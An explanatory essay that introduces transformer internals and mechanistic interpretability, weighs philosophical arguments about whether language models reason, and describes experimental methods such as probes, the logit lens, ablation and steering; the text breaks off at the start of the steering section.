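# What mechanistic explanations of transformer language models establish about model reasoning

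## What happens inside a transformer when it produces a word?

A transformer is a kind of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on large tables of numbers that training adjusts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies nearly all large language models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. These models take in text and output a probability for every word or word piece that might come next.

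People use these models for problems that seem to call for reasoning, but they disagree about whether anything inside the models counts as reasoning. Here, internal reasoning means computing intermediate results from the input and using them to reach the answer, whether or not the model writes them out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out whether models do this by examining the network itself. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this aim to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Successful work produces a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of which internal parts produce a behaviour and how, precise enough to predict what happens when someone changes a part.

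This section introduces the parts of a transformer using one short prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, which continued it with "Austin". The sizes quoted below mostly come from the original 2017 transformer, which is far smaller than today's models but has the same basic parts.

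### From text to vectors

Before the network runs, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. The Dallas prompt has ten tokens if each word is one token and the colon is another.

The network first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. In the 2017 model, each row is a list of 512 numbers. The prompt contains "the" twice, and both occurrences get the same row, so each token's position has to be encoded separately. Vaswani and colleagues did this by adding a second vector to each embedding, with values computed from sine and cosine functions of the token's position.

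From here on the model keeps one vector of this size at every token position. This is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The formulas leave out the rescaling that models apply to the vector around these steps to keep training stable. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The 2017 model had stacks of six layers, while GPT-3 has 96 layers.

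### One attention head, worked by hand

The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, which is the one for "is". At the start, that vector encodes little beyond the word "is" itself. Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions, so they have to bring in anything the prediction needs from "Dallas", one position back, or "capital", six positions back.

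Each head has learned matrices that turn the vector at every position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it may draw on, converts the comparisons into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. In a single formula,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values row by row and d is the length of a query. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1.

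This example computes an attention head's output at the third token of a three-token context. It uses invented numbers, with d = 2 and a query of (1, 0) at the third token.

| Position | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.58 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | (0, 10) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.28 | (0, 0) |

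The exponentials add up to 7.14, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.58 × (10, 0) + 0.14 × (0, 10) + 0.28 × (0, 0), or about (5.8, 1.4). Another learned matrix maps this short vector back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position 3.

Without the division by √2, the weights would have been a little more uneven, at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The effect grows with d. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. At d = 64, the size they used, typical scores without scaling would be around 8 or −8, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position. They suspected that this slows learning, because softmax then hardly responds to small changes in the scores.

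A fourth token would have had no effect. Language models set the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so those positions get weights of exactly zero and information flows only forward through the text.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's query and key matrices determine where information comes from, separately from its value and output matrices, which determine what information moves. In the table, position 3 has twice the weight of position 2 but adds nothing to the output because its value is zero. A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the 2017 model) and sums their outputs.

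The other half of the layer, the MLP, works on each position separately. In the 2017 version its formula is

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The first matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the max step (known as a ReLU) replaces negative values with zero, and the second matrix shrinks the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 middle values is a neuron. A neuron becomes active when the incoming vector matches the pattern in its column of W₁, and then adds its row of W₂ to the stream in proportion to how active it is.

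### From the last vector back to a word

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If "Austin" scores 5, "Dallas" 3 and "Texas" 2, and the other entries have negligible probability, the three probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

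Every part of the network adds its output to the same stream, so the scores can be written as a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as the token embedding's contribution plus one term for each head and one for each MLP layer. A researcher who treats the rescaling as constant can then calculate how much of the score for "Austin" came directly from a particular head. The sum does not show how much that head affected the score through later layers that used its output, and this indirect effect can be far larger.

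Everything up to this point is deterministic. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the randomness people notice in chatbots enters afterwards, when the software usually draws the next token at random from the probabilities, often after restricting the candidates. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together reach a threshold. With the invented numbers above, plain sampling would give "Dallas" about one time in nine, while always taking the most probable token would give "Austin" every time. So the model can produce "Austin" in one run and "Dallas" in the next from identical forward passes.

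The software then appends "Austin" to the prompt as an eleventh token, runs the network again and obtains a distribution for the twelfth. The mask on later positions keeps the new token from altering anything the model computed at the first ten, so the software can store and reuse those results. The new token also carries an outcome from the top of the network back to the bottom, which no stored vector does.

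### Parameters and activations

The numbers described so far are either parameters or activations. Parameters, or weights, are the entries of the matrices. Training sets them, and they are then the same for every input. Activations are what the model computes for a particular input, such as the queries and keys, the 0.58 in the table, and the vectors in the residual stream. In one layer of the 2017 encoder, the attention matrices hold about a million parameters and the MLP about two million, while the residual stream holds 512 activations per token. The prompt does not mention that Austin is the capital of Texas, so that fact must somehow be in the parameters. But the parameters would be the same for a prompt about Oakland, so only the activations can represent that this prompt is about Texas.

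Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text from the ones before, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which continues text of any kind. Later training with sample dialogues, ratings of answers or rewards for solved problems adjusts the same parameters further and turns the base model into an assistant. This changes the model's internal processing as well as its tone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model with its post-trained version and reports that reactions such as safety concerns appear in the post-trained model's activations while it is still processing the user's message.

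### Features, superposition and circuits

People can't directly interpret a list of 512 numbers, so interpretability research needs a more useful unit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of a network that classifies images, proposed the feature, which is a direction in activation space that stands for a property or concept. A direction is a particular weighted combination of the numbers, and the further a vector extends along it, the more strongly the feature is present. In Rai and colleagues' example, the token "dog" may activate features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". One vector can contain all three because vectors add.

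Some neurons represent a single concept, but others respond to several things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect by training very small networks to compress a set of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active kept only the two most important. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them, up to all five.

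Five directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, show why it matters that features are rarely active together. If each direction represents a feature, one feature at full strength also produces a reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each neighbouring direction and −0.81 on the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU sets all four false readings to zero. But if two features with a third between them are both at full strength, the middle one reads 0.62 and stays positive after the subtraction, while the two active ones partly cancel to 0.19 and are set to zero. A network can still work well despite such errors if the combination almost never occurs.

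Real models also face pressure towards this kind of packing. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* estimates that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain roughly a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. It is much less clear how far the geometry of the toy networks carries over to real models, as the toy-model researchers themselves acknowledged. Lindsey and colleagues, whose methods depend on features, still call the concept of a feature "fuzzy".

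To explain how a model uses its features, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected components or features that together carry out a task. In the image network, Olah and colleagues found a car detector that combines input from wheel and window detectors. Work on language models extends the term to connected attention heads and MLP layers. For the Dallas prompt, a "Dallas" feature might activate a "Texas" feature, which combines with a representation of "capital" to raise the score for "Austin". The architecture doesn't guarantee that such a circuit exists, so researchers have to look for it and test any candidate they find.

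### How depth limits a single forward pass

In a circuit like that one, the part that finds the capital of Texas can use "Texas" only after an earlier part of the network has written it to the residual stream. Two heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output, because both read the same input. Each step that depends on the one before therefore uses up some of the network's depth.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that information can travel at most L steps in one forward pass of any model with L layers, because each vector draws only on the layer below. A longer prompt adds computation in parallel but does not increase this limit. Only feeding a generated token back in allows further steps, so a model can gain computation by writing out its intermediate work.

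TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length and the number of levels stays fixed. A survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta collects proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. Most researchers believe that many problems an ordinary computer solves efficiently lie outside TC⁰, but the survey still listed the question as open in August 2026. Limits on transformers that rest on TC⁰ alone therefore usually depend on this unproven belief.

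*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit for one task without relying on an unproven assumption. The prompt contains L lookup tables and a query, and each lookup needs the result of the one before: i₁ = f₁(w₁), then i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), and so on up to i_L. A language model with L layers can do this only if its size grows as a power of the prompt length n, whereas far slower growth is enough with L + 1 layers.

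The theorem shows that depth matters as prompts grow indefinitely, but it sets no useful limit on what any model in use can do. It rules out models for which heads × head dimension × bits of precision is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L). For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, that bound is about 1.06, and no working model is that small.

A chain of L steps also doesn't always need L layers. The same paper notes that a transformer without the mask on later positions could handle this task with a number of layers proportional to log L. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes it as an open conjecture that composed functions in general require depth proportional to the number of compositions. The layer count is thus an upper limit on successive steps, and a trained model may take fewer. Two lookups, Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin,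 fit easily into a network of GPT-3's depth.

### What "explaining the model" can mean

Elhage and colleagues begin their analysis of transformers with a model that has no layers. It embeds the current token, then directly unembeds it to predict the next one. Given "Barack", a well-trained model of this kind would favour "Obama", and one could explain this prediction in three different ways.

There are three ways to explain why a transformer with no layers predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The first describes what the architecture computes. The model multiplies the current token's embedding by an unembedding matrix, and since nothing moves between positions, the prediction can depend only on that token. The second explains why training produced the behaviour. The best such a model can do is match how often each token follows each other token, and "Obama" often follows "Barack" in the training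 text, so training raised that score. The third identifies the procedure that the learned parameters carry out. The product of the embedding and unembedding matrices is a table with a row of next-token scores for each current token, and the model reads off the row for "Barack".

In this miniature, the first two answers practically determine the third because a table lookup is the only procedure available, but that is no longer true in a model with dozens of layers. The account of attention and MLP layers above applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it would apply equally to a copy with random parameters that produced gibberish. It can rule out some procedures, as the results on depth do, but it can't show which one the model uses. The training objective doesn't determine the procedure either, since it rewards "Austin" however the model arrives at it. Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution,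 a simple principle that has produced very intricate organisms.

At least two procedures could produce "Austin" for the Dallas prompt. The model might have memorised a direct association from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", or it might first compute "Texas" and then use it to find the capital. Only the second is internal reasoning in the sense defined earlier. "It only multiplies matrices" and "it only predicts the next word" are fair descriptions of the model whichever procedure it runs.

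## Can a system trained to predict the next word reason at all?

Some of the best-known arguments about whether language models reason are based on how training works or on the kind of calculation a network performs, rather than on what researchers find inside any particular model.

### What training penalises

Pretraining reduces a model's prediction error, or loss, which depends only on the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

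loss = −ln p

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, 3.00 when it gives it 0.05, and zero when it gives it 1. Training lowers the average loss over all the text.

When the same text can continue in different ways, a model minimises its average loss by matching how often each continuation occurs. Suppose 60% of the web pages that quote a certain riddle follow it with a popular wrong answer, and 40% with the right one. A model that assigns probability q to the wrong answer and 1 − q to the right one has an average loss of −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest (0.67) at q = 0.6. So the best possible predictor gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, even if something inside it could solve the riddle. Most of the sceptical arguments rely on this difference between predicting what people write and working out what is true.

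### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to convey. Understanding an expression, on their view, means recovering the intent behind it, and a text corpus contains the expressions without the intents.

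They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the line and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus avoids detection by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages drew that reply before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help her because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

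Bender and Koller tried the bear prompt on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and got advice such as punching the bear and running to the store. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They argued that this problem was beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-3 disproved this the same year. It also learned only by next-token prediction, yet it added two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples.

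The failed prediction doesn't refute their claim about meaning, but it suggests where the argument stops applying. The word "stick" refers to something outside the text, whereas "three plus five makes eight" states a relation among symbols, and text is full of instances of it. Reasoning seems more like the arithmetic case. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) points out that if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. He counts models' lack of contact with the world against saying that they have beliefs, but concludes that it is no reason to deny that they reason. Nothing in the story rules out the octopus learning to draw valid conclusions about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is.

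The argument also applies to fewer systems than people often assume. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they allow that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, or from data labeled with how sentences are related. Many current assistants learn from images, ratings and rewards as well as text, so they fall outside this definition.

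Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptical view its most famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms tend to combine. Part of their evidence came from experiments on BERT, another early transformer. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when researchers added altered examples so that certain words no longer hinted at the right answer. This is good evidence that BERT relied on those words in that test.

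The paper goes further and states that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But a description of the training data can't establish whether a network contains a model of something, because that is a question about its activations. Researchers found a representation of the board in a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

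### "It only predicts" and "it only multiplies matrices"

In Shanahan's view, someone who types "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in public text, not instructing it to make a deduction. On this account, a model that appears to reason is imitating well-formed arguments from its training data or its prompt.

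Shanahan considers whether language models can reason a harder question to settle than the one about belief, though people often quote him as if he had ruled reasoning out. He compares language models with theorem provers, programs that derive conclusions by fixed logical rules. A theorem prover deserves trust because the causal structure of its computation mirrors the structure of the inference. To trust a pure language model to the same degree, he writes, we would have to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism of that kind. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejected the reductionist reading of his earlier paper outright. That paper had claimed that many tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, and he now thought "cast as" would have been better.

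A blunter version of the argument, common online, is that matrix multiplication can't be reasoning. Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a page about a public debate on chatbots, similarly asks whether they are "just a mass of data and calculations" that simulates understanding. Taken literally, the matrix multiplication claim misdescribes the calculation, because transformers also apply ReLU and softmax steps between the multiplications. Without those steps, a hundred layers could do no more than one, since multiplying a vector by one matrix and then another gives the same result as multiplying it once by their product, W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x.

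*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) makes a related but more careful argument that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what transformers compute. It describes language models as implicit Markov kernels. A Markov kernel is a rule that assigns to each current state a probability distribution over the next one, and here the state is the text so far. The description is accurate, but it would also fit a program that searched for a valid proof and then printed it one token at a time, because it specifies which outputs follow which inputs but not the steps between them.

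The usual reply to all these arguments is that one system can be described at several levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three: what a system computes and why, which representations and procedures it uses, and how physical parts carry out those procedures. For the Dallas prompt, at the highest level, the model outputs probabilities for the next token. At the lowest level, chips multiply and add numbers. The two candidate procedures for reaching "Austin" belong to the middle level, which neither "it only predicts" nor "it only multiplies matrices" describes.

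This reply is correct, but it establishes very little. Descriptions at different levels are compatible, so we can't conclude that a model doesn't reason just because it computes with matrices. But weather forecasting programs and spam filters also have a middle level, and few people would say they reason for that reason alone.

### What the objective leaves open

Another reply, which Beckmann and Queloz also make, is that the training objective doesn't specify how a model must arrive at its predictions. If the correct next word is "Austin", two models that give it a probability of 0.84 both incur a loss of 0.17, however they computed that probability. The objective also doesn't prevent a model from planning beyond the next word. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often represented a rhyming word internally before starting the line that would end with it.

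Intermediate results save space, which is some reason to expect training to favour them. A model that answers five questions about the state each of 300 cities is in, such as the state's capital or governor, would need 1,500 associations if it stored every answer separately. If it instead stored each city's state and five facts about each of the 50 states, it would need 300 + 250 = 550, and it could answer all five questions about a new city once it had stored that city's state. But this saving doesn't show that training finds the second arrangement, and a large network may have room for both.

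Sceptics can fairly answer that the training objective affects behaviour, since models tend to make more errors when the correct answer is an improbable string of words. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) accepts that choosing a next word is a kind of inference but calls it "purely statistical". Its example is a model that outputs "fire" after "smoke" because the two words often occur together as cause and effect. This pairing may well explain why training produced the response, but it does not show what the trained model does with "smoke". The model may simply raise the score of one word, or it may represent a fire and use that to predict what the people in a story will do next.

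Most models in use have also had further training with a different objective. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole answers, and a procedure adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. If the right answer to the riddle earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 1 − q, which is highest at q = 0. A model that learns this perfectly never gives the popular wrong answer, however common it is on the web. Such a model has therefore learned to do more than continue text as people would.

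Shanahan was not persuaded by an early form of this reply. He wrote that training on human ratings still leaves a model of the distribution of words, only "slightly skewed" towards what raters approve of. He was writing before companies began rewarding models on a large scale for correct solutions, which can pull a model much further from typical human text. His other argument holds up better. He imagines raters with unlimited time who start with a model that outputs random tokens and, using only their approval, shape it into one as capable as a model trained in the ordinary way. He concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that made it. If he is right, neither next-token training nor reinforcement learning can settle whether a model reasons, because memorising a solution can produce a low loss and earn the reward for a correct answer just as reasoning can.

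Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept that recent models carry out a form of reasoning when they imitate thinking out loud, test the lines of thought they produce and try again. They still consider it fundamentally different from human reasoning, because it lacks grounding and common sense and is therefore brittle, but they think the parrot metaphor is no longer useful. Their argument is based on steps that the model writes out, so it leaves open how much reasoning happens inside a single forward pass.

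### A machine that converses without reasoning

If the training objective can't decide whether a system reasons, good performance can't decide it either, because a system could give sensible answers to everything without reasoning. Block designed a machine to show this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

The programmers of Block's imaginary machine list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the character consistent, they might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour. It would respond sensibly to anything during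 that time, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand and all the cleverness is theirs. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation contains 100 of them, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a counterexample only has to be possible to refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a critique of Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals that it isn't intelligent.

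GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (about 10¹¹), is too small to contain such a list. This rules out complete lookup, but not a smaller design that Block also describes, which combines a partial store of conversations with a set of tricks. Block took the tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out keywords such as "father" and returned stock replies. Some users found it surprisingly convincing. A sceptic can argue that a language model is a far more refined version of the same thing. The model's answers alone might never refute this, because a large enough collection of shortcuts could match a general method on any particular set of questions.

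Block says that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. He admits that he can't say exactly what his lookup machine is missing, beyond a certain "richness" of information processing.

### How much reasoning requires

Beckmann and Queloz try to fill in that missing part for the related notion of understanding, which they take to consist in grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when a single feature unifies the many ways in which one thing can appear. Their example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. State-of-the-world understanding adds factual connections between features, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, and sometimes the ability to track a changing situation.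 Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that captures the rule behind many facts, so the model no longer has to memorise them one by one.

They also require that a feature affect what the model does. A classifier might be able to recover the position of jet streams from a climate model's variables even if nothing in the model represents a jet stream, and nobody would conclude from this that the climate model understands jet streams. The bridge feature meets this requirement, since Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum.

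The tiers are useful because they apply to mechanisms rather than whole models. The same model can handle one task with a general rule and another with a crude association, so there is no single answer to whether it understands. But the tiers don't settle whether a model reasons, because Beckmann and Queloz distinguish understanding from abstract reasoning. A model could have an excellent feature for Texas without ever using it as a step towards something else.

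The philosopher Paul Boghossian sets a stricter standard, which *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses. He holds that people infer a conclusion from premises only if they take the premises to support it. It is not enough that one thought happens to trigger another. One motivation for this standard is that we hold people responsible for reasoning badly, which would make little sense if their conclusions merely happened to them. *How LLMs Might Think* also presents a reply by the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who think that people explicitly take the premises to support the conclusion only in "rich" inferences, and that much ordinary inference is less intellectual.

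### A working test

Researchers need a criterion they can check experimentally, and it is hard to see what measurement would show that a network takes one thing to support another. A more modest criterion is that the network produces an intermediate result that meets four conditions.

| Condition | In the Dallas example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from the input | The model arrives at Texas here, and at California if the prompt names Oakland | A fixed preference for "Austin" |
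| Represented | An identifiable internal state stands for Texas | A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" |
| Causally used | Changing that state to California changes the answer to "Sacramento" | Information that is present but idle |
| Reused in other contexts | The same state helps answer other questions about Texas, and prompts about other Texan cities also produce it | A trick that works for one prompt |

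Reuse matters because Block's machine also computes an intermediate result from its input, its place in the list of conversations, and this place determines the next reply. But each place belongs to one conversation and can't be used in any other. A model that uses one representation of Texas for hundreds of different questions is doing something the lookup machine can't. Reuse comes in degrees, so a model can pass clearly on one task and only marginally on another.

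Boghossian would say that the test is far too easy, and he has a point. A pocket calculator passes it, because in working out (3 + 5) × 2 it computes 8, stores it and uses it, and it would do the same in countless other sums. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that a calculator reasons will want to add a requirement, perhaps taking, consciousness or responsibility. Bender and Koller could grant that a model passes and still deny that it knows what "Texas" means. The test also doesn't require good logic, so a model that applied the same invalid rule everywhere would pass, although it wouldn't meet Shanahan's standard for trusting a system's arguments.

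Block might object for a different reason. He imagines a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. The simulation would presumably contain states that correspond to the person's intermediate thoughts, and these would meet all four conditions. Block thinks a computer simulating a philosopher this way still isn't doing philosophy.

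Others would find the test too demanding. People sometimes reach a conclusion through an idea they never use again, and it seems odd to deny that this is reasoning. Some philosophers also don't think internal mechanisms matter much. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as a human to know the language, even if it worked entirely differently inside. On that view, experiments on a model's activations can explain how it performs so well, but they can't overturn a conclusion that its behaviour already justifies.

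## How do experiments test whether an internal state is used to reach an answer?

To apply the four conditions to the Dallas prompt, a researcher has to find an internal state that represents Texas and show that the answer depends on it. Experiments can support claims of different strength about such a state. The weakest is correlation, meaning that an activation differs reliably between prompts about Texas and prompts about other states. Necessity means that the model stops answering "Austin" without that activation, and sufficiency means that putting it into a different run is enough to produce the Texan answer. Mediation means that the word "Dallas" affects the answer through this state. Of these claims, mediation is the closest to what people usually mean by an intermediate step, and establishing it normally takes several experiments.

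### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To look for Texas, a researcher could run the model on thousands of sentences about American cities, record the residual stream vector h at one layer, label each vector with the right state and train

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

where ŷ gives a probability for each state. Training changes only W and b and leaves the language model alone. If the probe then names the right state for new sentences, the state is decodable from h.

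But a probe can predict a state correctly even if the model never computed it. If "Dallas" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can learn to give vectors containing "Dallas" the label "Texas". Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they built a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

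A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could memorise almost anything, but the two would look equally informative from the real task alone. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

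*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks hardly resemble language, because a real word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in a control task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. It describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure that also accounts for how much effort a probe needs to extract a property.

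Researchers still use this kind of control, but they now design it around the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will correct that run's answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the average margin was about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

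Even a perfectly selective probe establishes only a correlation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute x + y, x + y + z, and z, and the output copies the second neuron. For the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first neuron, but changing that neuron from 3 to 300 leaves the output at 6. The network doesn't use the first neuron to reach its answer, so it would be wrong to conclude from the probe that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

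### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no trained classifier. It multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the model's own unembedding matrix, as though the network had ended there:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

If "Texas" ranked highest at some middle layer of the Dallas run and "Austin" only later, that order would suggest a two-step computation.

The logit lens assumes that middle layers already write in the format that the output matrix reads, and often they don't. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate adjustment for each layer, trained so that the reading matches the model's final prediction. This objective is poorly suited to finding intermediate steps, because it rewards finding "Austin" early and doesn't reward finding "Texas". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, reports evidence that the tuned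 lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, reads an activation as the words it would, on average, make the model more likely to say. A word that appears under the logit lens or the tuned lens is a good reason to run an experiment on that activation, but it is only correlational evidence.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation tests necessity. The researcher replaces the output of a component with zero, with its average over many prompts or with its value on an unrelated prompt, lets the rest of the forward pass run normally and measures the damage. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as

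necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation / performance before)

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and 18% after the ablation of three attention heads, the score for those heads is 0.8.

The drop in performance after an ablation can understate or overstate how much the model uses a component. A model may have two routes to the same answer, so that removing either one does no harm even though the model normally uses both. Replacing a component's output with a vector of zeros can also lower performance regardless of what information the component carried, because later layers may never receive such a vector in ordinary use and are disrupted by it. Ablating random components of the same size for comparison gives some idea of how much general disruption to expect.

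Removing a whole component is crude if the question is about one piece of information. Amnesic probing removes only what a probe has found. If w is the direction that a probe reads, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For a state h = (3, 4) and a probe direction w = (1, 1), the probe's reading h·w is 7 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the method subtracts 3.5 from each number in h and leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The reading along w is now 0, while the reading along the perpendicular direction (1, −1) stays at −1. A new probe may find the same property along another direction, so researchers usually repeat the step several times. If the model then gets worse at the task, the erased information probably mattered, provided that the erasure didn't also remove other information.

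Steering adds something instead:

h_new = h + αv

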